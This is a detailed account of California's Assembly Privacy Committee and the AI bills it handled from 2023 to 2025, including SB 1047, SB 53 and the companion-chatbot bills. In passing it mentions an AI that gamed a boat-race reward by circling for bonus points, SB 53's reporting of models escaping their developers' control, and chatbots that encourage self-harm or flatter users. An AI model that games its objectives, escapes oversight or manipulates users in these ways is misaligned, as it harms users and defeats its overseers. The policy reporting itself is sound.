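# California's Assembly Privacy Committee and AI Law, 2023–2025: Its Record and Influence

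## How the committee handles an AI bill and how its bills are counted

The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is a standing committee of the California State Assembly, the 80-member lower house of the state Legislature. It studies, amends and votes on bills before the full Assembly does, and most of the Assembly's bills on artificial intelligence pass through it. Several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in California, so a bill this committee considers can become a legal duty for companies whose products people use everywhere. From 2023 to 2025, the committee listed 60 bills under the heading "Artificial Intelligence" in its end-of-session summaries.

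The committee's home page, *Welcome to Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, lists its jurisdiction as privacy, personal information, data security, information technology, false advertising, charitable solicitations, weights and measures, and consumer protection in general. AI is not on that list, although the summaries include it among the committee's areas. The committee also oversees the California Department of Technology, and some AI bills give that department work. For instance, AB 302 of 2023 ordered it to inventory the high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies, meaning software that scores, ranks or recommends in decisions about people. (AB marks a bill that began in the Assembly, SB one that began in the Senate.) The committee has no direct power over private companies, and it cannot fine anyone or write regulations. It can change, pass or stop a bill, and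 it can hold informational hearings if the Speaker of the Assembly approves.

The committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* lists 11 members for 2024, eight Democrats and three Republicans. The *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* lists 15, eleven Democrats and four Republicans. A bill needs a majority of the whole membership, not just of the members present, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The required majority was six votes in 2024 and eight in 2025. Democrats could pass a bill without Republican votes in both years, with two votes to spare in 2024 and three in 2025.

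For most of this period, the committee's staff was two policy consultants, Josh Tosney and Julie Salley, and a secretary. The committee heard 80 bills in 2024 and 83 in 2025, on subjects from ticket sales to drones, or about forty a year per consultant. By mid-2026, its *Committee Staff* page also listed a third consultant and a science fellow.

Jesse Gabriel, a Democrat, chaired the committee during the 2023 hearings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda, replaced him on 21 November 2023 in a round of appointments that the Los Angeles Times reported in *California Assembly* (2023). The Office of Speaker Robert Rivas named her chair again for the 2025–26 session in *Speaker Robert Rivas Announces New Assembly Committee Chair Appointments* (2024). She also authored 11 of the 60 bills on the committee's AI lists, more than anyone else.

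### The path of a bill

The Assembly's Rules Committee assigns each bill to a committee unless a majority of the full Assembly sends it elsewhere, so the Privacy Committee does not choose its own bills. The Rules Committee can also move a bill to another committee that deals with the subject, according to a guide to the rules by the Sacramento news site California Globe. The Privacy Committee can protect its jurisdiction only indirectly. Its rules for 2025–26 require an author who expects to amend a bill into its jurisdiction to make a good-faith effort to show it the amendments early. If the author doesn't, the bill may never get a hearing.

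The committee decides whether to hear a bill, so a bill can die there without a vote. The Assembly made this discretion explicit on 3 December 2018 by changing one word in its standing rules, according to California Globe's *Assembly Rules Makes the Setting and Hearing of Bills Referred to Committee Explicitly Discretionary*. The vote was 59 Democrats to 20 Republicans. A bill gets at most three hearing dates, and each postponement by its author uses one up.

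Once a bill has a hearing date, its author must give the committee a background worksheet ten days before the hearing and any author's amendments by noon on the Friday eleven days before it. Organizations that want the staff analysis to mention their letters must send them by the Tuesday of the week before the hearing. Staff must write an analysis of every bill and publish it at least 24 hours before the hearing. The analysis covers existing law, the case for the bill, and the positions of supporters and opponents, and it often contains amendments the committee wants.

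Much of the bargaining over a bill is finished before its hearing. In the transcript of the hearing of 1 May 2025, published by the news organization CalMatters as *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Assemblymember Lori Wilson begins presenting a bill on police drone data by accepting the amendments in the analysis. Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, presenting AB 325, a bill against price-fixing through shared algorithms, thanks the staff for work "over the past few months" that made the bill stronger. Legislators about to ask for votes have good reason to be gracious, so her compliment is weak evidence of who changed what, but the months of contact are stronger evidence of early bargaining. Opponents may get less out of the process. Whitney Prout of the California Apartment Association complained at the same hearing that AB 325's backers had rejected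 the association's amendments.

Formally, the committee only recommends amendments. The full Assembly adopts them on the floor at the bill's second reading, as California Globe notes. The committee has leverage because it can withhold its vote from a bill whose author refuses the amendments.

At the hearing, each side gets two witnesses with two minutes each, and everyone else may give a name, an organization and a position. On 1 May 2025 too few members had arrived for a quorum, so the committee began as a subcommittee, taking testimony and leaving the votes for later. The chair may not preside over a bill if they are its lead author. If a majority of the full membership votes yes, the bill advances, usually with amendments, to its next committee or the floor. If the bill fails, the committee can reconsider it once.

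Many AI bills must also pass a second policy committee, where the Privacy Committee has no control over the outcome. Three listed AI bills of 2024 ended in other Assembly policy committees, one each in Judiciary, Public Safety, and Communications and Conveyance.

Any bill that the Legislature's lawyers mark as having a fiscal effect then goes to the Appropriations Committee of each house. Most of these bills go on the "suspense file", a holding list that Capitol Weekly describes in *Considering fiscal measures and the suspense file process*. The threshold is a cost of $150,000 in the Assembly and $50,000 in the Senate, according to California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Appropriations Committees' Actions*. A bill that creates duties for a state agency can easily reach these amounts, which are small for a state government. Each committee later decides on its whole file in one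 sitting. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules* allow no testimony at that vote, and even at the earlier hearing members are supposed to consider only the fiscal impact.

A bill that does not come off the file is "held in Appropriations", normally without a recorded vote on the bill itself. Its author may never find out why. When asked who had killed a child tax credit bill on the suspense file, Assemblymember Corey Jackson told CalMatters (2025), "You don't know in many cases." The policy committee that approved the bill has no vote at this stage. It may see the bill again only if the author offers amendments that make major policy changes. The Appropriations chair can then ask the Rules Committee to send the bill back to a policy committee.

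A bill that survives goes to the Assembly floor and then through the same process in the Senate. In 2024 a privacy bill could go to Senate Judiciary; by 2026 the Senate had a Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, which was holding hearings on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. If the Senate amends an Assembly bill, the Assembly must agree to the changes before the governor can sign or veto it. The Assembly Privacy Committee sees Senate bills only after the Senate has passed them. Of the 60 listed AI bills, 25 were Senate bills.

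### AB 2877: children's data and AI training

AB 2877 of 2024 shows that the committee can change a bill substantially but can do little to help it afterwards. Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 15 February 2024. The first version in CalMatters' *AB 2877* (2024) would have required board members of the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, to have experience in consumer rights. The Rules Committee referred that text to the privacy committee in March. On 18 April, five days before the hearing, Bauer-Kahan replaced it with a ban on using the sensitive personal information of anyone under 18 to train AI.

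Salley's staff analysis of AB 2877 (2024) explained that the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, restricted the sale and sharing of children's data but not its collection and use. It also explained that there is no practical way to remove data from a trained model without retraining from scratch, so a law meant to protect that data has to apply before training begins. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored the bill, and no one had filed opposition.

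The analysis also proposed to rewrite the bill:

- It lowered the age line from 18 to 16, to match the existing privacy law.
- It dropped the word "sensitive", so that the bill would cover all personal information.
- It turned a flat ban into a consent rule. A parent could authorize the use for a child under 13, and older children could do so themselves, but the developer then had to strip out identifying details and pool the data before training on it.
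- It limited "developer" to businesses that the privacy law already covered, which took government agencies out.
- It defined "training" and replaced the bill's definition of AI with a standard one that Bauer-Kahan was proposing for the whole of state law in another bill.

The resulting bill covered a narrower age range and fewer organizations, protected more data, and loosened the rules by allowing consent. It is hard to tell how much of this the committee demanded, since the bill's author chaired it. The analysis attributes the consent rule to the author's view that some beneficial AI needs children's data.

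AB 2877 was the fourth of 18 bills on the committee's *Agenda* for 23 April 2024; seven of the others are listed AI bills. The committee passed it 11–0, with all three Republicans in favor. Plural Policy's legislative history, *AB 2877* (2024), shows that the bill then passed Assembly Appropriations 15–0 on 8 May, the Assembly floor 73–0 on 20 May, and Senate Judiciary 11–0 on 25 June, with further amendments.

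AB 2877 reached the Senate Appropriations Committee on 5 August. The chair, Anna Caballero, announced 324 measures on that day's agenda, and all but one of the authors with bills bound for the suspense file had waived their presentations, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). Ten days later the Senate Appropriations Committee (2024) published its results for several hundred bills, with a few words on each. It listed AB 2877 as "Hold in committee", which ended the bill even though no legislator had cast a recorded vote against it.

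The list does not include reasons. Caballero said a budget deficit had pushed the committee toward less expensive bills and called the selection "an inexact process", as CapRadio reported in *California's suspense file shapes legislative agenda for final weeks of session* (2024). AB 2877 failed despite a unanimous vote in the policy committee, possibly because of its cost or because of objections that nobody raised in a hearing.

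### What counts as an AI bill

The two summaries are the best starting point for a count, but each contains two different counts of AI bills. The introduction gives a total for each subject, and the pages after it list the bills. For 2023–24, the introduction gives a total of 25 AI bills, but the list has 32. For 2025, the total is 20, but the list has 28.

Double listing probably explains much of the 2025 gap. The headline figures for all eight subjects add up to 90, the number of bills referred that year, so each bill is counted once. On the lists, six of the 28 AI bills also appear under a second subject: AB 853, AB 979, AB 1221, AB 1331, SB 238 and SB 683. If the committee counted all six under their other subject, the gap shrinks from eight to two. This is an inference from the totals, and it doesn't account for consumer protection, where the headline figure is 25 but the list has only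 20 bills. Some bills therefore seem to be sorted differently in the headline count.

The same explanation doesn't work for 2023–24, because no bill appears under two headings. Two of the 32 bills lost their AI content. AB 2370 became a bill on the qualifications of community college faculty, and SB 721 became one on student housing. Excluding both still leaves five bills unexplained.

Every count that follows covers "listed AI bills", meaning bills on the longer list, excluding resolutions. Anyone can check the list bill by bill, but it is not a complete register of AI legislation. AB 2877 is missing because the committee filed it under the California Consumer Privacy Act. AB 1791, on the provenance of digital content, is listed under internet platforms, while AB 3211, on much the same subject, is listed under AI. On the other hand, the 2025 list includes AB 222, which dealt with the electricity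 use of data centers.

A bill can also be on the list without having had a committee hearing. Across all subjects, the committee heard 80 of the 96 bills referred to it in 2024 and 83 of the 90 referred in 2025.

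## AI bills in 2023 and 2024

The committee's 2023–24 summary lists 32 AI bills, all from 2024 except AB 302, AB 331 and SB 721. Governor Gavin Newsom signed 15 and vetoed three, and the other 14 died in the Legislature. The summary marks the vetoed bills "Senate-In Floor Process" because a vetoed bill goes back to the house where it began, which can vote to override the governor.

| Outcome | Number | Bills |
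|---|---|---|
| Signed | 15 | AB 302, AB 1831, AB 1836, AB 2013, AB 2355, AB 2370, AB 2602, AB 2885, AB 2905, AB 3030, SB 896, SB 926, SB 942, SB 1120, SB 1288 |
| Vetoed | 3 | SB 892, SB 1047, SB 1220 |
| Held in Appropriations | 7 | AB 331, AB 1856, AB 2652, AB 3204, SB 721, SB 893, SB 933 |
| Died in another Assembly policy committee | 3 | AB 1873, AB 2512, AB 2811 |
| Died in the Senate at the end of the session | 2 | AB 2930, AB 3211 |
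| Died in the committee | 2 | AB 3050, AB 3058 |

Only two of the 32 bills died in the committee. Seven died in the Appropriations committees, six in the Assembly and one (AB 1856) in the Senate. Fourteen of the 15 new laws deal with AI. The exception is AB 2370, which lost its ban on replacing community college teachers with AI before it was signed.

Five of the bills that died closely resembled bills that Newsom signed, so the number of dead bills overstates how many ideas failed. AB 1856, which died, and SB 926, which became law, both aimed to make it a crime to create and distribute intimate deepfakes of real people without their consent. Other overlapping bills covered AI-generated child sexual abuse images (AB 1873 and SB 933 died, AB 1831 passed), robocalls with artificial voices (AB 2512 died, AB 2905 passed) and a working group on AI in schools (AB 2652 died, SB 1288 passed). Republicans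 wrote three of the five bills that died, while Democrats wrote all four that became law.

AI bills did about as well as the rest of the committee's work. Across all subjects in 2024, Newsom signed 41 of the 96 bills referred to the committee, or 43 percent. He signed 14 of the 29 listed AI bills from that year, or 48 percent. (The summary's headline figure for AI bills in 2024 is 22, another mismatch between its totals and its list.)

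Most of the new laws cover a single use of AI, such as a digital replica of a performer, a political ad, or an insurer's decision to deny treatment. Bills that would have put general duties on AI developers, or on everyone who uses AI to make decisions about people, mostly failed. AB 2013 and SB 942 are the main exceptions.

### The February 2024 briefing and AB 2885

On 27 February 2024, before taking up most of the year's bills, the committee held its first informational hearing on AI since 2018. Bauer-Kahan told members that the Assembly alone had more than 30 new AI bills and that she wanted to shape them into "a single regulatory framework", according to the transcript from CalMatters. She also invited the chairs of other committees likely to see AI bills. Staff had prepared a background paper, *Understanding AI* (2024).

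The first witness was Brandie Nonnecke, director of the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley. She started with the basics, explaining how a program that labels anything round, red and stemmed an apple would accept a tomato and reject a green apple. She also described an AI that was trained to win a boat race by collecting points and learned to circle endlessly for bonuses instead of finishing.

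She warned members against "chasing the hype" around generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound), since older and simpler systems were already making decisions about people. She preferred the European Union's approach, which regulates systems according to the risk of their use. Asked by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks whether the industry was regulating itself effectively, she said no. She also warned that outside auditors would need oversight, because companies could otherwise pay for easy certification.

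Nonnecke also discussed definitions of AI, the subject of the next panel. A 2020 federal law described AI as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had dropped "human-defined" from its version. Nonnecke considered the difference important because the field was moving toward systems whose objectives no person had specified.

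AB 2885, Bauer-Kahan's bill to define AI throughout state law, came before the committee seven weeks later. California's codes already used the term in several places without defining it. According to the committee's analysis, *AB 2885* (2024), staff took the wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and made minor changes. The definition covers a system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit". The definition's opening phrase, "engineered or machine-based", also appears in the NIST version that Nonnecke had shown the members.

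Staff proposed AB 2885 for the consent calendar, the list of uncontroversial bills that a committee passes together without debate. FastDemocracy (2024) records 71 votes for it in the Assembly, and CalMatters' *AB 2885* (2024) shows that it became law on 28 September.

A common definition saves companies and courts from working out a new meaning of "AI" for every statute, but it is broad. As Nonnecke told the members, even the software that picks posts for a social media feed is AI. The definition therefore helps little in identifying which systems need regulating, and legislators have to set the scope of each bill by the type of decision, the number of users or the amount of computing power.

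The committee quickly replaced the definition in SB 942 with the new wording, and SB 896 and SB 1047 carried nearly the same text. But Bauer-Kahan's own AB 2930, heard on the same day as AB 2885, still had the phrase "human-defined objectives".

### AB 331 and AB 2930: automated decisions

AB 302, by Assemblymember Chris Ward, was the only listed AI bill to become law in 2023. It covers only the state's own systems. The Department of Technology had to inventory high-risk automated decision systems by September 2024 and must report on the inventory every year until 2029. The reports go to the committee and to a Senate committee, according to the committee's analysis, *SB 896* (2024).

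AB 331, which Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, would have covered private companies as well. It passed the committee and Assembly Judiciary, but Assembly Appropriations held it. She brought it back in 2024 as AB 2930, with concessions to business. The new bill removed individuals' right to sue companies and left enforcement to public authorities. It also required companies to send impact assessments to the state's Civil Rights Department only when the department asked, instead of sending every assessment within 60 days.

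AB 2930 covered decisions with serious consequences for people, in areas such as hiring, housing, health care and criminal justice. It would have required developers of decision software, and organizations using it, to assess the software every year for discriminatory effects. Those organizations would also have had to tell people when software would play a part in a decision about them. If the software alone made the decision, a person could have asked for another process, if technically feasible. A violation involving discrimination could have cost $25,000.

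The committee's analysis, *AB 2930* (2024), supported the bill with cases of software that had learned from biased records. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool in 2015 after finding that it marked down women, because it had learned mostly from men's résumés. A tool for estimating whether a vaginal birth would be safe after a cesarean gave Black and Latino patients lower odds of success, and doctors performed more cesareans on them. Staff wanted California to act before the technology became unmanageable, and compared it with "social media, greenhouse gases, guns, and urban sprawl".

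The amendments made the bill stricter. The original text covered software only if it was a "controlling factor" in a decision, so an employer might have avoided coverage by having someone rubber-stamp the result. The amendments changed the test to "substantial factor". They also barred developers from offering discriminatory tools, extended the period for keeping assessments from two years to five, and allowed the Civil Rights Department to sue. The analysis describes all of these as the author's amendments, but the author was also the chair, as with AB 2877.

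Microsoft and Workday, which sells personnel software, supported the bill. Workday argued that waiting was unworkable and that rules would build trust in AI. The California Chamber of Commerce and dozens of trade groups opposed it. They considered the bill too broad and the right to opt out impractical, and they wanted only the attorney general to enforce it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed the bill, arguing that one set of standards could not fit so many kinds of decisions.

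A coalition of unions, privacy groups and consumer groups offered to support the bill only if it was amended. The amendments met its requests on definitions, notice and legal remedies, but not its demand for independent auditors or its request to leave the management of existing employees out of the bill.

Staff raised two problems that the amendments did not resolve. The Civil Rights Department did not have enough people to run enforcement hearings, and the California Privacy Protection Agency was drafting overlapping rules.

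On 15 August 2024, Senate Appropriations narrowed the bill to employment, removed its duties for state and local agencies, and left enforcement to the civil rights agency alone, as LexBlog reported. The bill reached the last stage before a Senate floor vote and died there when the session ended.

No one has fully explained in public why either bill failed. The Senate's cuts suggest that cost mattered, since they removed most of the work for government. They also left few parties satisfied with AB 2930. The bill still covered hiring, which would have affected nearly all the business groups. For unions and their allies, it no longer covered housing, health care or criminal justice, but it kept the workplace provisions that had worried them. Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018.

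### SB 1047: frontier models

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the most ambitious bill on the list. It covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. When the committee heard the bill on 18 June 2024, the largest model had used about a tenth as much computing. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The fine for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, which would be more than $10 million for a newly trained model.

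Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney, who wrote the committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), openly defended the bill. They set out to correct "misconception" about it, called its requirements "not onerous", and described basic risk assessments as the least that Californians should expect from the industry. They argued mainly that leading developers already claimed to do most of what the bill required.

The bill originally exempted developers from most of its duties if they certified, before training a model, that it would have no dangerous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because developers cannot test a model before it exists. The committee agreed, but it responded by deleting the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to comply.

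Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, got more relief. They had feared liability for failing to shut down copies on other people's computers, but the amended duty covered only copies they controlled.

Other amendments tightened the bill:

- Audits by outside firms, which had been voluntary, became mandatory from 2028.
- A developer could no longer avoid the rules by copying its own model to different hardware and calling the copy a "derivative".
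- The bill had told developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. Staff looked the word up in a dictionary, decided that it might mean only trying not to, and replaced it with a prohibition.
- A new state division could change the computing threshold from 2027, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models.

Staff admitted that the bill's threshold for retraining was questionable. A company became responsible for someone else's model only if it retrained the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. According to OpenAI, a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (word fragments). GPT-4's original training reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many, though that figure was leaked and may be unreliable. A small amount of retraining might therefore make a safe model dangerous while the original developer remained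 responsible for it.

The committee passed SB 1047 by 8–0, with all eight Democrats in favor and the three Republicans not voting, according to the committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024). The Republicans also did not vote on SB 942 that day or, two weeks later, on SB 892, which concerned government purchases of automated decision systems. SB 1047 also passed by wide margins in the Senate (32–1) and Assembly Judiciary (9–1), according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The bill continued to change after June, and the final version kept the board but dropped the separate division.

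The bill's sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argued that California had to act before a disaster. The Chamber replied that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses and exposed developers to liability for what others did with their models. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, predicted that the rules would entrench the largest companies.

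Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to using size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

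Nonnecke had given the committee a similar warning in February, when she predicted that companies would stay below any computing threshold. The amendments addressed only part of this problem, because they let the state lower the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum. A dangerous model that cost less would have remained exempt until the Legislature changed the law. But the bill's supporters never presented it as a complete AI law, and a rule for the largest models does not prevent other rules for smaller ones. Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53 and told the committee that SB 1047 had passed both houses with bipartisan support, according to CalMatters.

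### AB 2013 and SB 942: training data and labels

According to IAPP's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Tracker*, AB 2013, by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data on their websites. The bill was on the committee's agenda for 30 April 2024, and Newsom signed it on 28 September.

A week before that hearing, the committee took up a more demanding bill on the same problem. Bauer-Kahan's AB 3204 would have required organizations to register with the state's privacy agency, and pay a fee, if they trained AI on the personal data of 1,000 or more people or households. The committee's analysis, *AB 3204* (2024), argued for disclosure because developers had gathered data so carelessly that one widely used image collection contained 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material. The same argument applies to AB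 2013. The Chamber of Commerce, bankers and the trade group TechNet opposed the registry, and the bill died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. AB 2013 did not require a registry, which may have helped it through the fiscal committees.

The main test of AB 2013 has been a federal lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in December 2025 to block the law. xAI argued that the required disclosures would reveal its trade secrets and compel it to speak.

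*SB 942* (2024), the committee staff's analysis of Senator Josh Becker's bill, describes a three-step plan against deepfakes: label artificial content as fake, label camera recordings as real, and make large platforms display the labels. Wicks's AB 3211 covered all three steps and died in the Senate. SB 942 covered only the first, for AI systems with more than a million monthly users.

The version of the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 942* (2024) required providers to register with the state and to put both visible and hidden labels on AI content. By the time the bill left the Assembly committee, it no longer required registration, and providers only had to offer users the visible label. The hidden label, which staff considered "more important by far", remained compulsory. The committee's amendments required it to convey the provider, the system and its version, the time, the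 altered parts and a unique identifier. A provider also had to offer a free tool for detecting its own system's content, and to revoke the license of any customer that disabled the labels.

Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, doubted that detection would work and pointed to a tool that had judged parts of the United States Constitution likely to be AI-written. Staff answered that a provider has the much easier task of recognizing only its own output, which it could do by keeping a coded record of everything its system produces. They were less confident about watermarks, because a screenshot can remove one and a forger can add one to a real photograph by running it through an AI system. The bill therefore does not prescribe a method. Becker presented it as a way for consumers to find out whether AI had made what they were seeing. TechNet, the Chamber and other industry groups opposed it.

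The committee passed SB 942 by 8–0, again without Republican votes, and Newsom signed it on 19 September 2024 (*Senate Bill No. 942*, 2024). Becker proposed changes to the law before its main duties took effect on 2 August 2026. His SB 1000 would end the requirement to offer visible labels and extend the law to providers with fewer than a million users, according to the California Senate's *SB 1000* (2026). The Senate passed SB 1000 by 33–1, and it came before the committee on 16 June 2026.

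## AI bills in 2025 and their fate by late 2026

The committee's 2025 summary lists 28 AI bills. By the end of that year Newsom had signed ten and vetoed three, and the other 15 had stalled or failed in the Legislature. Some of those 15 could still pass in 2026, the second year of the two-year session.

| Outcome at the end of 2025 | Number | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 10 | AB 316, AB 325, AB 489, AB 621, AB 853, AB 979, SB 53, SB 243, SB 524, SB 683 |
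| Vetoed | 3 | AB 1064, SB 7, SB 11 |
| Held in Appropriations | 8 | AB 222, AB 410, AB 1221, AB 1405, SB 52, SB 69, SB 384, SB 833 |
| On the inactive file | 3 | AB 1018, AB 1331, SB 503 |
| Pending in a policy committee | 3 | AB 412, SB 238, SB 420 |
| Defeated on the Assembly floor | 1 | SB 295 |

(The inactive file is a list of bills set aside on the floor of either house.) Newsom signed 36 percent of the listed AI bills. Across all subjects, he signed 35 of the 90 bills referred, or 39 percent, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

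MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, counts 48 AI bills in 2025 because it includes bills from the whole Legislature, even those that never reached this committee. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, counts only seven signed AI bills, probably because it defines an AI bill more narrowly than a list that includes laws on price-fixing and the commercial use of a person's likeness.

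As in 2024, the Privacy Committee stopped very few bills. Two, SB 238 and SB 420, were still pending there at the end of the year, and SB 238's author had pulled it from the July agenda. Appropriations committees held eight bills, five of them in the Assembly. Buffy Wicks, who chairs Assembly Appropriations, also sits on the Privacy Committee. On 16 July she voted for SB 52 and SB 384, on pricing algorithms, and for SB 833, on AI in critical infrastructure, which passed 15–0, according to the Privacy Committee's roll calls. Assembly Appropriations then held all three.

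Some of the failed bills duplicated others. Four of the 28 bills dealt with software that helps competitors coordinate prices, and one of them, AB 325, became law. Wicks's AB 853 revived most of her AB 3211, which failed in 2024. It requires large platforms to let users see data on where content came from, and camera makers to offer a way to attach such data to recordings. Another new law, AB 316, bars companies from defending against a lawsuit by arguing that their AI acted on its own. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives a patient's misdiagnosis as an example of the harms the law covers.

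### SB 53: frontier models

For the first half of 2025, Wiener's successor to SB 1047 contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Wiener was waiting for a report from the experts Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The report came out in June, and Wiener added several of its recommendations to the bill just before the committee's hearing on 16 July. According to a CalMatters transcript, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin complained that the committee had had about a week to review the material and noted that the staff analysis was 53 pages long.

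The new text required large developers to publish their safety protocols and follow them. Wiener called it a transparency bill, in contrast to SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and created liability. He accepted the committee's amendments, which limited the bill to companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue and required them to report dangerous incidents to the authorities within 24 hours.

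The bill also required audits by outside firms starting in 2030. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) says the committee added this requirement. That may be right, but audits were already under negotiation. Wiener told members that he had argued about them in the Judiciary Committee the night before. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody understood the technology better than its developers and that the requirement would create a "cottage industry" of auditors.

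Bloomberg Law reported the vote as 9–0, but the official roll call shows 10–0, probably because Bauer-Kahan kept the roll open for absent members. Diane Dixon, the Republican vice chair, voted for the bill, while the other three Republicans and two Democrats did not vote. Irwin voted yes but urged Wiener to settle his differences with the opposition and make sure the governor could support the result.

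The audit requirement was still in the bill when the Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) analyzed it on 20 August. By 5 September it was gone. In its analysis of the revised text, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed a dozen other changes since July, nearly all of which weakened the bill:

- The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
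- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology would instead send the Legislature recommendations each year.
- Risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally would go to the state in confidence, in summary form, instead of to the public.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.

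The Assembly had amended SB 53 so heavily on the floor that its rules required the bill to return to the committee. The committee heard it again on 11 September, near the end of the session, and approved it 12–1 without restoring the audits. Alexandra Macedo, a Republican who had said in July that she looked forward to supporting the bill on the floor, cast the only no vote. SB 53 then passed the Assembly 57–7 and the Senate 29–8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

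The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Such developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Qualifying incidents involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

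For each new model, these companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how far they involved outside evaluators. Frontier developers with less revenue need to publish only basic information. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be, so a company with a weak framework complies as long as it publishes the framework, follows it and describes it honestly.

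#### The charge that lobbying weakened the bill

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that industry lobbying had greatly weakened SB 53. For example, the July text required companies to report any theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, that could create a safety risk. The final law requires them to report a theft only if someone dies or is injured. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, said an earlier warning matters because a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards.

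The Public Press also calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that kills 50 people comes to $20,000 per life. This is misleading because the fines punish companies for breaking the law's disclosure and reporting rules, not for causing deaths. Wiener had told the committee in July that the bill created no new liability for harm.

The bill clearly became weaker, but it is harder to show who weakened it. Wiener's spokesman said the changes came from talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocates, safety experts and academics. When the Public Press asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's staff said they could not answer. Several of the cuts match what the industry wanted, especially the removal of audits. But the Chamber and its allies also wanted the law to focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and to allow at least 60 days to correct violations,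 according to the California Legislature's floor analysis (2025). The final law does neither, and they never dropped their opposition.

Newsom probably had more influence than any company, because he had vetoed the previous bill and could veto this one. According to CalMatters, Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, told the committee that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Companies could still have influenced the amendments by lobbying the governor. Billen's account also doesn't explain why the bill lost its audits, since the governor's own experts had recommended third-party assessment.

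The September text made the bill stricter in one respect, lowering the number of deaths that defined a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Bauer-Kahan had told Wiener at a hearing that 100 "seems like a lot".

### SB 243 and AB 1064: companion chatbots

Two bills in 2025 dealt with companion chatbots, conversational AI designed to maintain a social relationship with the user. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 became law. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis line. An earlier version would also have required regular outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed.

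Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 went much further than SB 243, which sets out how a company must respond when a conversation becomes dangerous. AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was "foreseeably capable" of certain behavior, such as encouraging self-harm, having sexually explicit exchanges with a child, providing unsupervised therapy or flattering the user excessively. Companies would have had to make such behavior unlikely before offering the chatbot to children.

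Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. He called the harms "abhorrent" but argued that the restrictions were so broad that they amounted to a ban on chatbots for minors, perhaps unintentionally. He wrote that teenagers would live with AI as adults and had to learn to use it safely. He promised to work with legislators in 2026 on a new bill that would build on SB 243.

The dispute is about the word "capable" in AB 1064. No developer can guarantee that a chatbot will never produce a harmful reply, so a strict reading of the bill might have covered almost any companion chatbot. The word "foreseeably" narrows the test, but a company would not have known by how much until a court decided. A cautious company would have excluded minors altogether, as Newsom feared. The bill's supporters might have accepted that, since the company would have had to prove the product was safe before a child used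 it.

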